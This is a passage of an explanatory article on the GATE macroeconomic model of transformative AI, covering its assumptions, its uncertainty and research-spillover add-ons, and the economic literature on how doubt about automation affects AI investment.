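# Investor uncertainty, labour reallocation and research spillovers in macroeconomic models of transformative AI

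## What does a macroeconomic model of transformative AI assume before anything is added?

Macroeconomic models of transformative AI are sets of equations describing how an economy would grow if AI systems took over much of the work that people now do. Researchers use them to estimate how fast output might rise and how much it would be worth spending to achieve that growth. The estimates differ enormously. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, with others who think AI could plausibly bring explosive growth, meaning that world output would grow by more than 30% a year.

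GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is one of the more detailed macroeconomic models of transformative AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, released it in March 2025 with an interactive version in which anyone can change the assumptions. In *GATE*, Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) call it an integrated assessment model, a term used in climate economics for a model that joins a physical process to an economy so that each affects the other. The physical process in GATE is the build-up of computing power.

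The model starts from an idealised economy, and users can then switch on optional add-ons that make it less ideal. The add-ons are hard to understand without knowing the economy they modify.

### From investment to output and back

Part of each year's output goes into chips and data centres for AI, and into research on better chips and algorithms. This spending raises the amount of computing available. Some of it goes to training, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and the rest goes to running the trained systems, which supplies labour on those tasks. Output rises, and some of the extra output goes back into AI.

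The model's first step is growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. If a better algorithm halves the computation a job needs, effective compute doubles with no new chips. A better algorithm also improves every chip already in place, while a better chip design helps only with chips not yet bought. At the start of a simulation, hardware efficiency grows by 27.5% a year and software efficiency by 70%. These growth rates depend on research spending raised to the power λ, the returns to research spending. λ is 0.14 by default, so doubling the budget makes technology improve only about 10% faster. Progress also gets harder as efficiency rises, and it stops at assumed technical limits.

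The next assumption is the automation function, which relates the effective compute used in training to the fraction of work tasks AI can do. AI starts out able to do 10% of tasks, and more training compute doesn't raise that fraction until it crosses a threshold. The fraction then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, until AI can do every task at 10^36.5 effective FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). The largest training run at the start uses 5 × 10^25, nearly eleven orders of magnitude less. By default, automation happens over the last 55% of those orders of magnitude, so the threshold is near 10^30.6, and each tenfold increase in compute beyond it lets AI do roughly another 15% of all tasks. Extra compute while a system is running can substitute for some of the training, making a given training run equivalent to one up to about 300 times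 larger.

These numbers matter a great deal, and the evidence for them is thin. The 10^36.5 figure comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, which is based on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Epoch AI's documentation describes the figure as highly uncertain and lists it, along with the 55% "FLOP gap" and the returns to research, among the parameters that matter most. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin changed the gap to 40%, which delayed the jump in growth from 2027 to 2028. Fradkin complained that nobody knows the right value.

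Once AI can do a task, the number of "digital workers" on it is the compute running on that task divided by the compute needed to match one person. Matching a year of human work takes 10^15 effective FLOP on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. So the 10^28 effective FLOP available at the start would be enough for ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task, or ten thousand on the hardest if AI could do it.

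GATE then combines all the tasks into one measure of labour, T, using a substitution parameter ρ that says how well more of one task makes up for less of another:

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

Here Tᵢ is the labour, human and digital, on task i. A negative ρ means that scarce tasks hold back the total. If equal numbers of people work on every task, and AI then supplies unlimited labour on a third of the tasks while nothing changes on the rest, T rises by a factor of only about 1.87. Economists call this the bottleneck effect, or the Baumol effect, and it is the main limit on growth in the model. The value of ρ, −0.65, comes from a meta-analysis by Michael Knoblach and colleagues of how well capital substitutes for labour, not how well one task substitutes for another. Benzell doubts that any single number could work, since it would have to cover tasks as different as trimming hedges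 and driving a bus. He advises users to choose a lower ρ than the average pair of tasks would suggest, because the few tasks that are hard to replace hold back the total.

Finally, labour combines with other inputs to make output:

Y = A T^(1−α−μ) K^α F^μ

Y is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and F is anything in fixed supply, such as land and natural resources. The exponents set how strongly output responds to each input. With α at 0.35, doubling capital alone raises output by about 27%. μ is zero by default, which removes F from the equation. That leaves labour with an exponent of 0.65, so the 1.87-fold rise in T from the example raises output 1.5-fold.

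GATE holds A, the general level of technology, constant. AI in this model therefore never invents anything that makes the rest of the economy more productive, an omission that Erdil and colleagues say might make the results too conservative. All the acceleration comes from labour. In an ordinary economy, investment can add more machines but not more people, so each new machine adds less output than the one before. As AI takes over tasks, investment can buy labour as well. Once AI can do every task, investment can expand T and K together, and doubling both doubles output.

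### The planner

In GATE, a social planner decides how much output to reinvest. The planner is an imagined decision-maker who allocates the whole economy's resources to maximise a representative household's lifetime welfare. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research, and divides compute between training and running AI models. Social planners are standard in growth theory, where the general setting is known as the Ramsey–Cass–Koopmans model, but GATE's planner has more kinds of investment to choose from.

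Two parameters describe the planner's preferences. The discount rate, β, is 5%, so welfare ten years from now counts for about 61% as much as welfare today, before an adjustment for population growth. Risk aversion, η, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Erdil and colleagues give it as 1.45 in their table of defaults and as 1.5 in the text. At 1.45, a household that has doubled its consumption values another dollar 37% as much as before.

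The name "risk aversion" is slightly misleading here, because the baseline contains no risk. Instead, η makes the planner reluctant to give up consumption now for a future in which everyone will be richer anyway. By the standard rule for this kind of model, the return on investment has to equal β plus η times the growth rate of consumption. If consumption is growing at 20% a year, the required return is 5% + 1.45 × 20%, or 34% a year. The planner still invests heavily, because the returns from automation are high enough to meet this requirement.

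Adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding a stock of capital or computing hardware quickly, keep the planner from buying everything at once. Adding to a stock at a rate that would double it in a year costs 1.5 times the normal price for ordinary capital and ten times the normal price for computing hardware. The higher figure for hardware is meant to reflect how hard it is to expand chip factories and their suppliers. Hardware also wears out or becomes obsolete at 30% a year, compared with 6.5% for other capital.

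| Parameter | Default | Range open to users |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution parameter (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
| Output elasticity of capital (α) | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Output elasticity of fixed factors (μ) | 0 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Discount rate (β) | 5% a year | 3% to 7% |
| Risk aversion (η) | 1.45 | 1 to 6 |
| Training compute for full automation | 10^36.5 effective FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| FLOP gap | 55% | 40% to 80% |
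| Steepness of compute adjustment costs (χ) | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Initial GWP | $110 trillion | $105 to $115 trillion |

### Three idealisations

The model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every economically useful task, including physical work, for which the model requires no robots. It also assumes that the planner is certain of this and knows the automation function exactly.

The model also assumes that when AI takes over a task, the people who did it spread out immediately, and at no cost, over the tasks that still need people. Going from half of all tasks automated to three quarters therefore doubles the number of people on each remaining task, which eases a bottleneck that would otherwise tighten.

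The planner also counts every benefit of research, whoever receives it, whereas a firm that pays for a better algorithm would normally count only its own share of the gains.

GATE has an optional change for each of these. Epoch AI's publications differ on how many of them count as add-ons, but the mathematics is the same. Erdil and colleagues list two, for uncertainty and for research benefits, and treat the movement of workers as a setting inside the automation part of the model. The documentation labels all three as add-ons, and an earlier version of it from Epoch AI refers to "three main add-ons".

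### When a planner's choices match a market's

GATE models the world economy as if a single planner ran it, partly for convenience, since this avoids guessing how competition between AI companies will work. There is also a theoretical reason. By the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, competitive markets reach an efficient outcome if there is a market for everything people value, buyers and sellers are well informed, no firm can set prices, and nobody's actions have unpriced effects on others. If everyone is alike, as the representative household implies, the efficient outcome is also the one a planner would pick.

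Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, pointed out that with sufficiently complete markets, the planner's solution is the same as the market's, except for research. Research is an exception because it has spillovers, which are benefits that go to someone other than the funder. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and produces $3 billion of benefits, but the company doing the work can capture only $800 million, with the rest going to rivals and customers. The company would not fund this project, although a planner would. Golub added that good enough markets for intellectual property could in principle fix this, because the company would be paid for what others gain.

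Erdil and colleagues warn that the gap may bias their results substantially upwards, since improvements in chips and algorithms drive everything else in the model. The bias isn't necessarily upward, though. Golub pointed out that AI research can also do unpriced harm, and that companies racing for a monopoly may overinvest. Benzell and Fradkin also raised the race problem. Benzell thought rival laboratories would waste effort by duplicating one another's training runs, and would have divided GATE's training figures by five to account for five leading laboratories. Fradkin guessed that underinvestment is the bigger effect, but neither he nor Benzell had an estimate to settle the question.

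### The baseline projections

With the default settings, the planner spends heavily on AI from the first year. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, put this spending at 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho reported $25 trillion for 2025, or 24% of world output. Epoch AI estimates that major AI firms spent about $200 billion in 2024, less than a hundredth of the $25 trillion figure.

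The model's best plan starts with a jump in investment for two reasons. Workers worldwide earn something like $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value, so it can be worth spending large sums now to bring full automation forward. The planner also chooses the best plan from the first year on, and nothing in the model ties that plan to what investors were doing the year before.

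In the model's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do just 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires AI to be able to do between 50% and 70% of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho call the default path far too aggressive to be plausible, and growth of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at around one in a thousand. Benzell argued that even if AI immediately matched people at all non-physical work, perhaps a quarter of jobs could change hands without new equipment, and nearly all of those would have to do so within two years. Benzell also set the model's parameters as pessimistically as it allowed and still got 10% world growth in 2030. This is more serious than one bad default, because it suggests that no permitted choice of parameters makes the near-term numbers look ordinary.

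Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the model, found its 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median expectation. His main objection was that GATE in effect ignores AI systems that outperform people in speed or quality, and so misses how much they might accelerate research. He and the economists who think the baseline is too fast can both be right, since his criticism concerns how quickly the technology can improve and theirs concerns how quickly an economy can reorganise.

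Epoch AI says that the model's outputs are conditional on its assumptions and are not Epoch's forecasts, and recommends using the model more for qualitative patterns than for numbers. The developers added the three add-ons after looking for missing forces that might make the results less extreme. Potlogea and Ho report that growth still becomes explosive around full automation with all three switched on. They left the add-ons off by default because they worried that continuing to add bottlenecks would force the model to produce the answer they wanted.

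## How can a model represent investors who doubt how far automation will go?

Unlike the planner in GATE's baseline, real investors don't know the automation function. *GATE* introduces the uncertainty add-on because investors who don't know how far automation will go may be more cautious about paying for it in advance.

### Uncertainty outside the model and inside it

The simplest way to handle an uncertain parameter is to run the model several times with different values. A researcher who doubts that full automation takes 10^36.5 effective FLOP can also try 10^34 and 10^39. GATE offers ready-made sets of parameters at the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile. The Monte Carlo method is more thorough. The researcher draws each uncertain parameter at random from a probability distribution, solves the model, and repeats this many times to get a spread of results.

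These methods represent the researcher's uncertainty but don't make the agents in the model uncertain. *Optimal climate policy* (Crost and Traeger, 2013) points out that Monte Carlo analysis resolves all uncertainty before the first period, so it is little more than an averaged sensitivity analysis. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025), which reviews climate-economy models of the same general type as GATE, adds that the method ignores aversion to uncertainty because the decision-maker never has to weigh possible outcomes against each other.

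Suppose AI is equally likely to automate every task or never get beyond 30% of them. In half of the Monte Carlo runs, the planner knows about the 30% limit and spends modestly on AI. In the other half, the planner knows that full automation is coming and spends a great deal. Average spending across the runs falls in between, but no planner chose that amount. A real investor has to set one budget this year without knowing which case will occur, and it will turn out too large in one case and too small in the other. GATE's add-on makes the planner choose under the same uncertainty.

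### Futures that look the same at first

A user of the add-on starts by listing some possible ceilings on automation. A ceiling, ζ, is the largest share of tasks that AI will ever be able to do, however much compute goes into training. Each ceiling defines one possible automation function:

fᵢ(C) = min( f̄(C), ζᵢ )

Here C is effective training compute, including the boost from extra compute while a system runs, and f̄ is the baseline automation function. A function with a ceiling of 50% equals f̄ until AI can do half of all tasks, and stays flat after that.

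The user then gives each function a probability, G(fᵢ), with the probabilities adding up to 100%. GATE uses five functions by default and allows up to 20. It has no default ceilings or probabilities, so any result from the add-on depends on the user's chosen beliefs. Everyone in the model shares these beliefs, since there is only one decision-maker.

GATE's other defaults imply how much compute reaching each ceiling takes and how much difference the ceiling would make. The last column of the table compares an economy that has unlimited digital labour on every task below the ceiling, with people moving freely to the remaining tasks, to an economy that has only human workers.

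| Ceiling on tasks AI can do | Effective training compute needed to reach it | Largest possible rise in labour (T) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10^31.9 FLOP | 2.5-fold |
| 50% | 10^33.2 FLOP | 5.8-fold |
| 80% | 10^35.2 FLOP | 59-fold |
| 100% | 10^36.5 FLOP | Unlimited |

Even with a ceiling of 80% on the share of tasks AI can automate, the economy's effective labour can still grow 59-fold. This helps to explain why Epoch AI generally finds that the model behaves similarly when the ceiling is high but below 100%. Doubt about whether AI will get past 30% of tasks matters much more.

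The functions share the same threshold and slope and differ only in their ceilings, so the planner is unsure how far automation will go but knows how much compute each step takes. *GATE* justifies this choice by arguing that observation would soon rule out a function with a different shape. The planner would see automation running ahead of or behind that function's curve and would discard it.

That defence is weak for the start of a simulation. The baseline function is flat until the largest training run has grown more than a hundredfold, and a function that needed a thousand times more compute for full automation would be flat over the same range. Nobody could distinguish the two functions from observations in that period, which is when the baseline planner decides to spend a fifth of world output on AI. Even with the add-on switched on, the planner knows the highly uncertain 10^36.5 figure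 exactly.

Given these beliefs, the planner chooses the decisions, d, that give the highest expected welfare:

maximise Σᵢ G(fᵢ) · U(d, fᵢ)

U(d, fᵢ) is the household's lifetime welfare if the planner makes decisions d and function i is the true one. If the planner thinks two functions are equally likely, welfare under each gets a weight of one half.

The planner also knows that it will learn more later, so d is a tree of decisions rather than a single path. While every function is still possible, the planner can set only one budget for each year. Once automation reaches a ceiling, the tree splits into one branch for decisions if automation stops there and another for decisions if it continues. A baseline run already optimises about 800 numbers (five for each of 160 years), and each further branch adds more, so a short list of ceilings helps limit the computation.

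### How the planner learns

As training compute grows, the planner sees what share of tasks AI can do, and discards every function that disagrees with what it has seen. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again total 100%:

new G(fᵢ) = old G(fᵢ) / (sum of old G over the functions still possible)

This is Bayes' rule for noiseless evidence. Every remaining function predicted the observation with certainty, so their relative odds stay the same.

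Epoch AI's documentation gives an example in which investors start with a 50% probability on a ceiling of 50% of tasks, 30% on a ceiling of 80%, and 20% on full automation. Once AI automates more than 50% of tasks, investors rule out the first ceiling. The rule above divides each of the other two probabilities by the 50% that remains, which gives 60% and 40%. The documentation instead gives 55% and 45%, because it splits the discarded 50 percentage points evenly between the other two.

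| What AI can do so far | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 80% | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% of tasks | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Just over 50%, paper's rule | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Just over 50%, documentation's figures | 0% | 55% | 45% |
| Over 80% of tasks, either rule | 0% | 0% | 100% |

It is unclear from the paper and the documentation which rule the software uses, but the paper's rule is the consistent one. Investors initially see a 50% chance that automation will pass the first ceiling. If it does, the paper's rule raises their probability of full automation to 40%, and 50% × 40% equals the 20% they started with. An even split would raise it to 45%, and 50% × 45% is 22.5%. Investors using that rule would know in advance that learning will, on average, make them more optimistic, so they should already be more optimistic.

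The difference is small in this example but can be large. With starting beliefs of 50%, 49% and 1%, the probability of full automation once automation passes the first ceiling would be 2% under the paper's rule and 26% under an even split.

Under either rule, learning is abrupt. All three functions are identical up to 50% of tasks, so the planner learns nothing from progress in that range. AI could go from automating 10% of tasks to 49%, and the planner would still see a 50% chance of a stall. One more step would then rule out a stall. Real investors would probably treat steady progress as some evidence of more to come. The planner also learns nothing from the passage of time, because the only way to find out whether a ceiling exists is to train a system large enough to reach it.

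How long doubt lasts therefore depends on where the ceilings are. Potlogea and Ho had investors assign equal probability to a 30% ceiling and to full automation. Under the default automation function, the share of tasks that AI can do rises from 10% to 30% in the first 22% of the range of compute (measured in orders of magnitude) over which automation happens. After that, investors are as certain as in the baseline.

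### How doubt reaches spending

The planner keeps buying hardware until the last unit costs as much as the planner expects it to be worth. Doubt about automation lowers that expected value. How much this reduces spending depends on how steeply costs rise with the speed of expansion, and in GATE they rise very steeply.

Let x be the fraction by which the planner expands the stock of computing hardware in a year, before subtracting wear. GATE's adjustment costs have an exponent of 4 and a timescale of 2 years by default. The total cost of the expansion, as a multiple of what the existing stock would cost at normal prices, is then

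total cost = ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8

The cost of the last unit, as a multiple of its normal price, is the derivative of this:

marginal cost = (1 + 2x)^3

When the stock doubles in a year (x = 1), the last unit costs 27 times its normal price.

Suppose, as an illustration rather than a simulation result, that doubt halves what the planner expects a unit of hardware to be worth. The planner then stops expanding when marginal cost reaches half its previous level. Marginal cost rises with the cube of 1 + 2x, so 1 + 2x falls to 79% of its former value (one divided by the cube root of two). When x is large, the 1 hardly matters, and the expansion falls by about a fifth. Total cost rises with the fourth power, and 0.794^4 is about 0.40, so spending falls by about 60%.

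| Yearly expansion without doubt | Yearly expansion with half the payoff | Fall in expansion | Fall in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 41% | 64% |
| 100% | 69% | 31% | 61% |
| 200% | 148% | 26% | 60% |
| 500% | 387% | 23% | 60% |

GATE's projections are mostly in the range where these approximations are reasonable. Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE*, projected that investment in compute might exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times its level at the time. By the cost formula, a fiftyfold rise in spending would take an economy from adding 50% a year to its hardware to adding about 210%.

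How much money investors hold back is a poor measure of how much doubt delays automation. The planner gives up the most expensive part of the expansion first, which saves most of the money but loses a much smaller share of the hardware. Similarly, with the returns to research spending, λ, at 0.14, halving the value of faster technological progress would cut the research budget by about 55% but slow that progress by only about 11%.

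Under the cost formula, a Monte Carlo average can also differ greatly from what an uncertain planner would choose. Suppose that a stall has a probability of 50% and would make new hardware worthless. The planner then builds nothing in half of the Monte Carlo runs and builds at full speed in the other half, so average spending and expansion are both 50% lower than they would be with no risk of a stall. A single planner who doesn't know whether a stall will happen cuts spending by about 60% but, when x is large, cuts expansion by only about 20%. Building at a moderate pace in every case is much cheaper than building at full speed in half of them.

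In GATE itself, a 50% chance of a stall would cut the payoff by less than half. Hardware is still useful after a stall because it can run AI on all the tasks below the ceiling, and each unit is worth more when the planner builds fewer of them. In Potlogea and Ho's simulations, the uncertainty and research add-ons together lowered initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, a smaller fall than in the illustration.

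Risk aversion, by contrast, pushes spending down. In the baseline, η measured only the planner's reluctance to give up consumption now for a richer future. With several possible futures, it also measures how much more the planner values extra consumption in the poorer ones. At the default η of 1.45, if consumption were five times as high under full automation as after a stall, an extra dollar would be worth about a tenth as much to the planner under full automation. Much of the return on AI investment comes in the richer future, so the planner values the investment less than its expected dollar return would suggest.

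η sets both the planner's aversion to risk and its attitude to the timing of consumption, so users can't vary the two separately. Raising η to make the planner more afraid of a stall also raises the return it requires when there is no doubt. For consumption growth of 20% a year, doubling η from 1.45 to 2.9 raises the required return from 34% to 63%. Cai describes climate models that avoid this problem with Epstein–Zin preferences, a way of measuring welfare that has separate parameters for risk and the timing of consumption.

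### Why the add-on never shows a bust

GATE's simulations always follow the highest ceiling that investors consider possible, so in the example with beliefs of 50%, 30% and 20%, AI ends up able to do every task. The investors' doubts may have been reasonable given what they knew, but they never prove correct, and the planner receives only good news.

*GATE* requires the user's list of possible ceilings to include full automation and treats it as the true ceiling, because the project is mainly about what happens to the economy on the way there. According to Epoch AI's documentation, however, a user can leave full automation out, and the highest ceiling on the list then becomes the true one. If a user puts a 100% probability on a ceiling of 80%, automation stops at 80% of tasks. But the planner then knows about the ceiling from the beginning and never pays for anything beyond it.

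The add-on can therefore delay investment, but it can't produce a bust, in which investors have paid for automation that doesn't arrive. The planner allows for a bust when setting the budget, which is one reason the budget is smaller. But the simulation shows only the future in which the investment pays off, and in the documentation's example investors gave that future a probability of just 20%.

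The resulting path is too optimistic if read as an average over possible futures. If the investors in the example are right about the odds, in half of all futures AI never automates more than 50% of tasks. The economy would then have given up consumption to build hardware intended partly for training more capable systems, even though more training would no longer make them more capable. At GATE's depreciation rate of 30% a year, about half of that hardware would be gone in a little over two years if nobody replaced it.

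The mathematics doesn't require this restriction. The updating rule works whichever function is true, and the planner's tree already has a branch for automation stopping at each ceiling. If users could choose the true ceiling separately from the investors' beliefs, the same equations could show how much investors had overbuilt by the time progress stopped. Users can already model the opposite mistake. If they assign a 99% probability to a ceiling of 30% and 1% to full automation, investors in the model badly underestimate AI.

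## Does uncertainty reduce AI investment or increase it?

Doubt about automation makes GATE's planner spend less on AI, but in economic theory uncertainty can also give investors reasons to spend more. The net effect depends mostly on how investors get new information and on whether they expect to be rich or poor if AI succeeds.

Suppose a data centre costs $100 million, and AI is equally likely to stall or take off. The data centre earns nothing if AI stalls and $240 million if AI takes off, so it earns $120 million on average. Ignoring interest, an investor who was certain of earning $120 million would build it and gain $20 million.

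### Waiting and learning

An investor who can't undo a project has a reason to wait for news before starting it. Ben Bernanke made this argument in 1983, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed it at length in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Suppose everyone will know within a year whether AI has stalled. Building the data centre now would gain the investor $20 million on average. Waiting and building only if AI takes off would gain $140 million half the time, or $70 million on average. Uncertainty therefore cuts this year's spending from $100 million to nothing, even though this investor doesn't mind risk.

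A larger payoff from a takeoff doesn't change the decision. If a takeoff paid $400 million, building now and waiting would each gain $80 million in value, and waiting would still be worth $50 million more than building now. Bernanke called this the bad news principle. Waiting helps only by avoiding the loss, so only the size and likelihood of the loss matter.

The principle fails if delay is costly. In an AI takeoff, rivals might win the customers before a late investor builds. In the example, building now is better if waiting a year would cost the investor more than $100 million of the takeoff earnings.

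The argument for waiting also fails if waiting reveals nothing, as it does for GATE's planner. Suppose that only a $10 million pilot project would show whether AI will take off. Running the pilot and building only if it succeeds is worth $60 million on average, so the investor spends $10 million this year instead of $100 million.

If the data centre instead costs $130 million, an investor certain of earning $120 million would spend nothing. An investor with uncertain earnings would run the pilot, because half the time it leads to a gain of $110 million. After paying for the pilot, the investor is $45 million ahead on average. Uncertainty has raised this year's spending from zero to $10 million. It delays projects that would have gone ahead anyway, but it can also lead investors to start projects that look unprofitable on average.

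### Rich or poor when AI succeeds

Risk aversion can also work in either direction. In the example of the $100 million data centre, without the pilot or the chance to wait, an investor buys a small share. The investor's consumption doubles if AI takes off and stays the same if AI stalls. The data centre pays only if AI takes off, and at GATE's default risk aversion (η) of 1.45, an extra dollar is then worth 37% as much to the investor as it would be after a stall.

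Suppose instead that the investor loses their job in a takeoff, so their consumption falls by a quarter. An extra dollar is then worth about 1.5 times as much to them after a takeoff as after a stall, and the data centre serves as insurance against the job loss.

| Investor's consumption after a takeoff | Value of an extra dollar, compared with a stall | Sure sum worth as much as the data centre's earnings |
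|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 0.37 | $64 million |
| Stays the same | 1 | $120 million |
| Falls by a quarter | 1.52 | $145 million |

The odds and the earnings are the same in every row. Compared with a certain $120 million, uncertainty nearly halves the data centre's value to an investor who shares in AI's gains, and raises it by about a fifth for an investor whom AI makes poorer. GATE has a single representative household that receives all the world's output, so it leaves out the investor in the last row.

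*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models that investor. AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, who lists some of their mistakes in a preface. In the model, a typical household can buy publicly traded shares but not the private stakes held by a group of AI owners. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity" that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from publicly traded AI companies also more than triple, because those companies become a larger part of a larger economy.

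Chen uses a risk aversion of 4, at which a dollar is worth more than three times as much to the household after a singularity as before. With a 1% chance of a singularity each year, AI shares trade at about twice the price of other shares per dollar of dividends. AI shares insure the household only partially, because it can't buy the founders' stakes. If it could, most of the price difference would disappear.

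High share prices make it cheaper for AI companies to raise money, so this motive should increase AI investment, but Chen's model leaves out this effect because nobody in it decides how much to build. The same fear of displacement could also turn people against AI. Chen argues that households that can't insure themselves may prefer to block AI development even when a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. According to the preface, the formal result is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk.

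### Rare large gains

An investment that will probably disappoint can still be worthwhile if its rare successes are large enough. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use this idea to infer managers' expectations from technology companies' spending.

Wachter and Wachter's data cover Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, whose combined capital spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. As of May 2026, forecasts for that year totalled about $755 billion, equivalent to 2.4% of US GDP. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. The 2027 figure of $1,090 billion is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, because no company had published a forecast.

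They assume that spending in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. If AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year, the companies must have started with a stock worth $620 billion. In the model, the most profitable stock of equipment rises in proportion to AI productivity. If productivity jumps by a factor b, the companies expand their stock b-fold in 2024 and then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years. Their total purchases from 2024 to 2027 are then

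purchases / starting stock = 1.75b − 0.75

Actual and planned purchases add up to $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times the starting stock, which gives a b of about 2.7. A smaller jump in productivity would make the spending unprofitable. The result depends a lot on timing. When Wachter and Wachter put the expansion at the end of the period instead of the start, in slides from May 2026, the implied jump was between 3.4-fold and 5-fold.

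They then suppose that there is a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years at the end of the decade. They chose 50% to make the uncertainty as large as possible, without basing the figure on data.

| Further jumps | Probability | Total gain in GDP | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
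| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% |

The average gain across the scenarios is about 26%, and more than half of it comes from the singularity scenario. A company that planned only for the most likely outcome would invest too little.

In 2028, before anyone knows whether another jump in productivity is coming, the 50% chance of one raises the most profitable stock of AI equipment from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion. This increase comes from better average prospects rather than from uncertainty itself, although Wachter and Wachter attribute it to the option value of a boom. A 50% chance of a 2.7-fold jump raises average productivity 1.85-fold. If companies were certain of a 1.85-fold rise, they would hold about $3,080 billion of equipment in the same model, slightly more than under uncertainty. The possibility of rare large gains therefore increases investment relative to a forecast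 that ignores them, but not relative to a certain gain of the same average size.

Overbuilding is also less costly for AI than for industries with long-lived equipment. If no further jump comes, the most profitable stock falls back to $1,763 billion. At 25% depreciation, the companies could get there in about two years by not replacing what wears out. This weakens the case for waiting, at least for chips, though buildings and power plants last much longer.

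At best, spending reveals what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point to the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Companies may also be racing for a market that only one of them can win, in which case each company's plans could be sensible given its own hopes, even though those hopes couldn't all come true. Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company and get productivity jumps ranging from 2-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. The method might also understate managers' optimism, because cautious managers and companies protecting a monopoly invest less than their beliefs would justify.

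Spending data also don't show how much companies spend because they are confident that a jump has already happened and how much because they hope for later ones. Wachter and Wachter attribute all spending through 2027 to the first jump and acknowledge that their estimate would be lower if companies did some of that spending in anticipation of later jumps. Still, $755 billion is about 3% of the $25 trillion a year that GATE's default planner would spend. Managers who shared that planner's certainty would probably be spending more, although no company could capture all the benefits that the planner counts.

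### Precaution and rivalry

People who are unsure about their future income tend to save more, which economists call precautionary saving. A standard formula shows how this affects the safe interest rate, r:

r = β + ημ − ½η²σ²

Here β is the discount rate, μ is the average growth rate of consumption (in logarithms), and σ is the standard deviation of that growth. The last term is the effect of precaution. At an η of 1.45, it lowers the interest rate by only 0.04 percentage points when σ is 2%, as in an ordinary economy, but by 4.2 points when σ is 20%, as it could be in an economy that AI might transform.

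More saving doesn't necessarily increase AI investment, because worried savers prefer safe assets. Wachter and Wachter's estimates of interest rates and risk premia show how the two effects can cancel. The risk premium is the extra return investors require for holding the economy's risky wealth instead of a safe bond. The table gives the results for an extreme case in which AI makes up the whole economy and has a 4% chance of a productivity jump each year.

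| Risk aversion | Safe interest rate | Risk premium | Total required return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.85% | 1.84% | 7.69% |
| 3 | 4.16% | 3.53% | 7.69% |
| 6 | 3.18% | 4.51% | 7.69% |

More risk-averse households save more, which lowers the safe rate, but they also demand a higher premium for taking risks. These effects cancel, so the return that a typical risky investment has to earn doesn't change. They cancel exactly only because of a particular assumption about households' willingness to shift consumption over time, which Wachter and Wachter keep separate from risk aversion. Still, the result shows why greater risk aversion need not reduce investment overall.

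Competition between households could increase saving much more than precaution does. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI will take over all human labour at an unknown date, and productivity growth will jump from 1.8% to 30% a year. The income that workers used to earn will then go to households according to their wealth, so every household wants to be richer than the others when AI arrives.

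Maresca takes the likelihood of each arrival date either from Ajeya Cotra's forecasts or from Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters. With rivalry, a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more of the AI labour.

| Arrival forecast | One-year rate, no rivalry | One-year rate, rivalry | Thirty-year rate, no rivalry | Thirty-year rate, rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
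| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

Without rivalry, households initially run down their capital to consume more, because they expect to be much richer later. With rivalry, they save about 80% of output at first. Interest rates rise despite this saving because lenders give up the chance to hold capital, which carries a claim on future AI income. The households start out identical and save the same amount, so none gains a larger share of the capital, and they would all be better off if they could agree to save less.

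Maresca describes the saving rates as extreme and expects real-world frictions to moderate them. The model also reveals little about AI investment specifically, because households accumulate ordinary capital, and the date of AI's arrival and the amount of AI labour are fixed. Their saving therefore can't bring AI forward or produce more of it. The model does show that a competitive motive, missing from GATE because its planner has nobody to compete with, can turn a reason to save less into a reason to save much more.

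### Booms that begin with a mistake

GATE's uncertainty add-on can't show what happens when investors expect too much. Caballero (2026) studies this case in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* and finds that their excessive optimism can leave the economy permanently richer.

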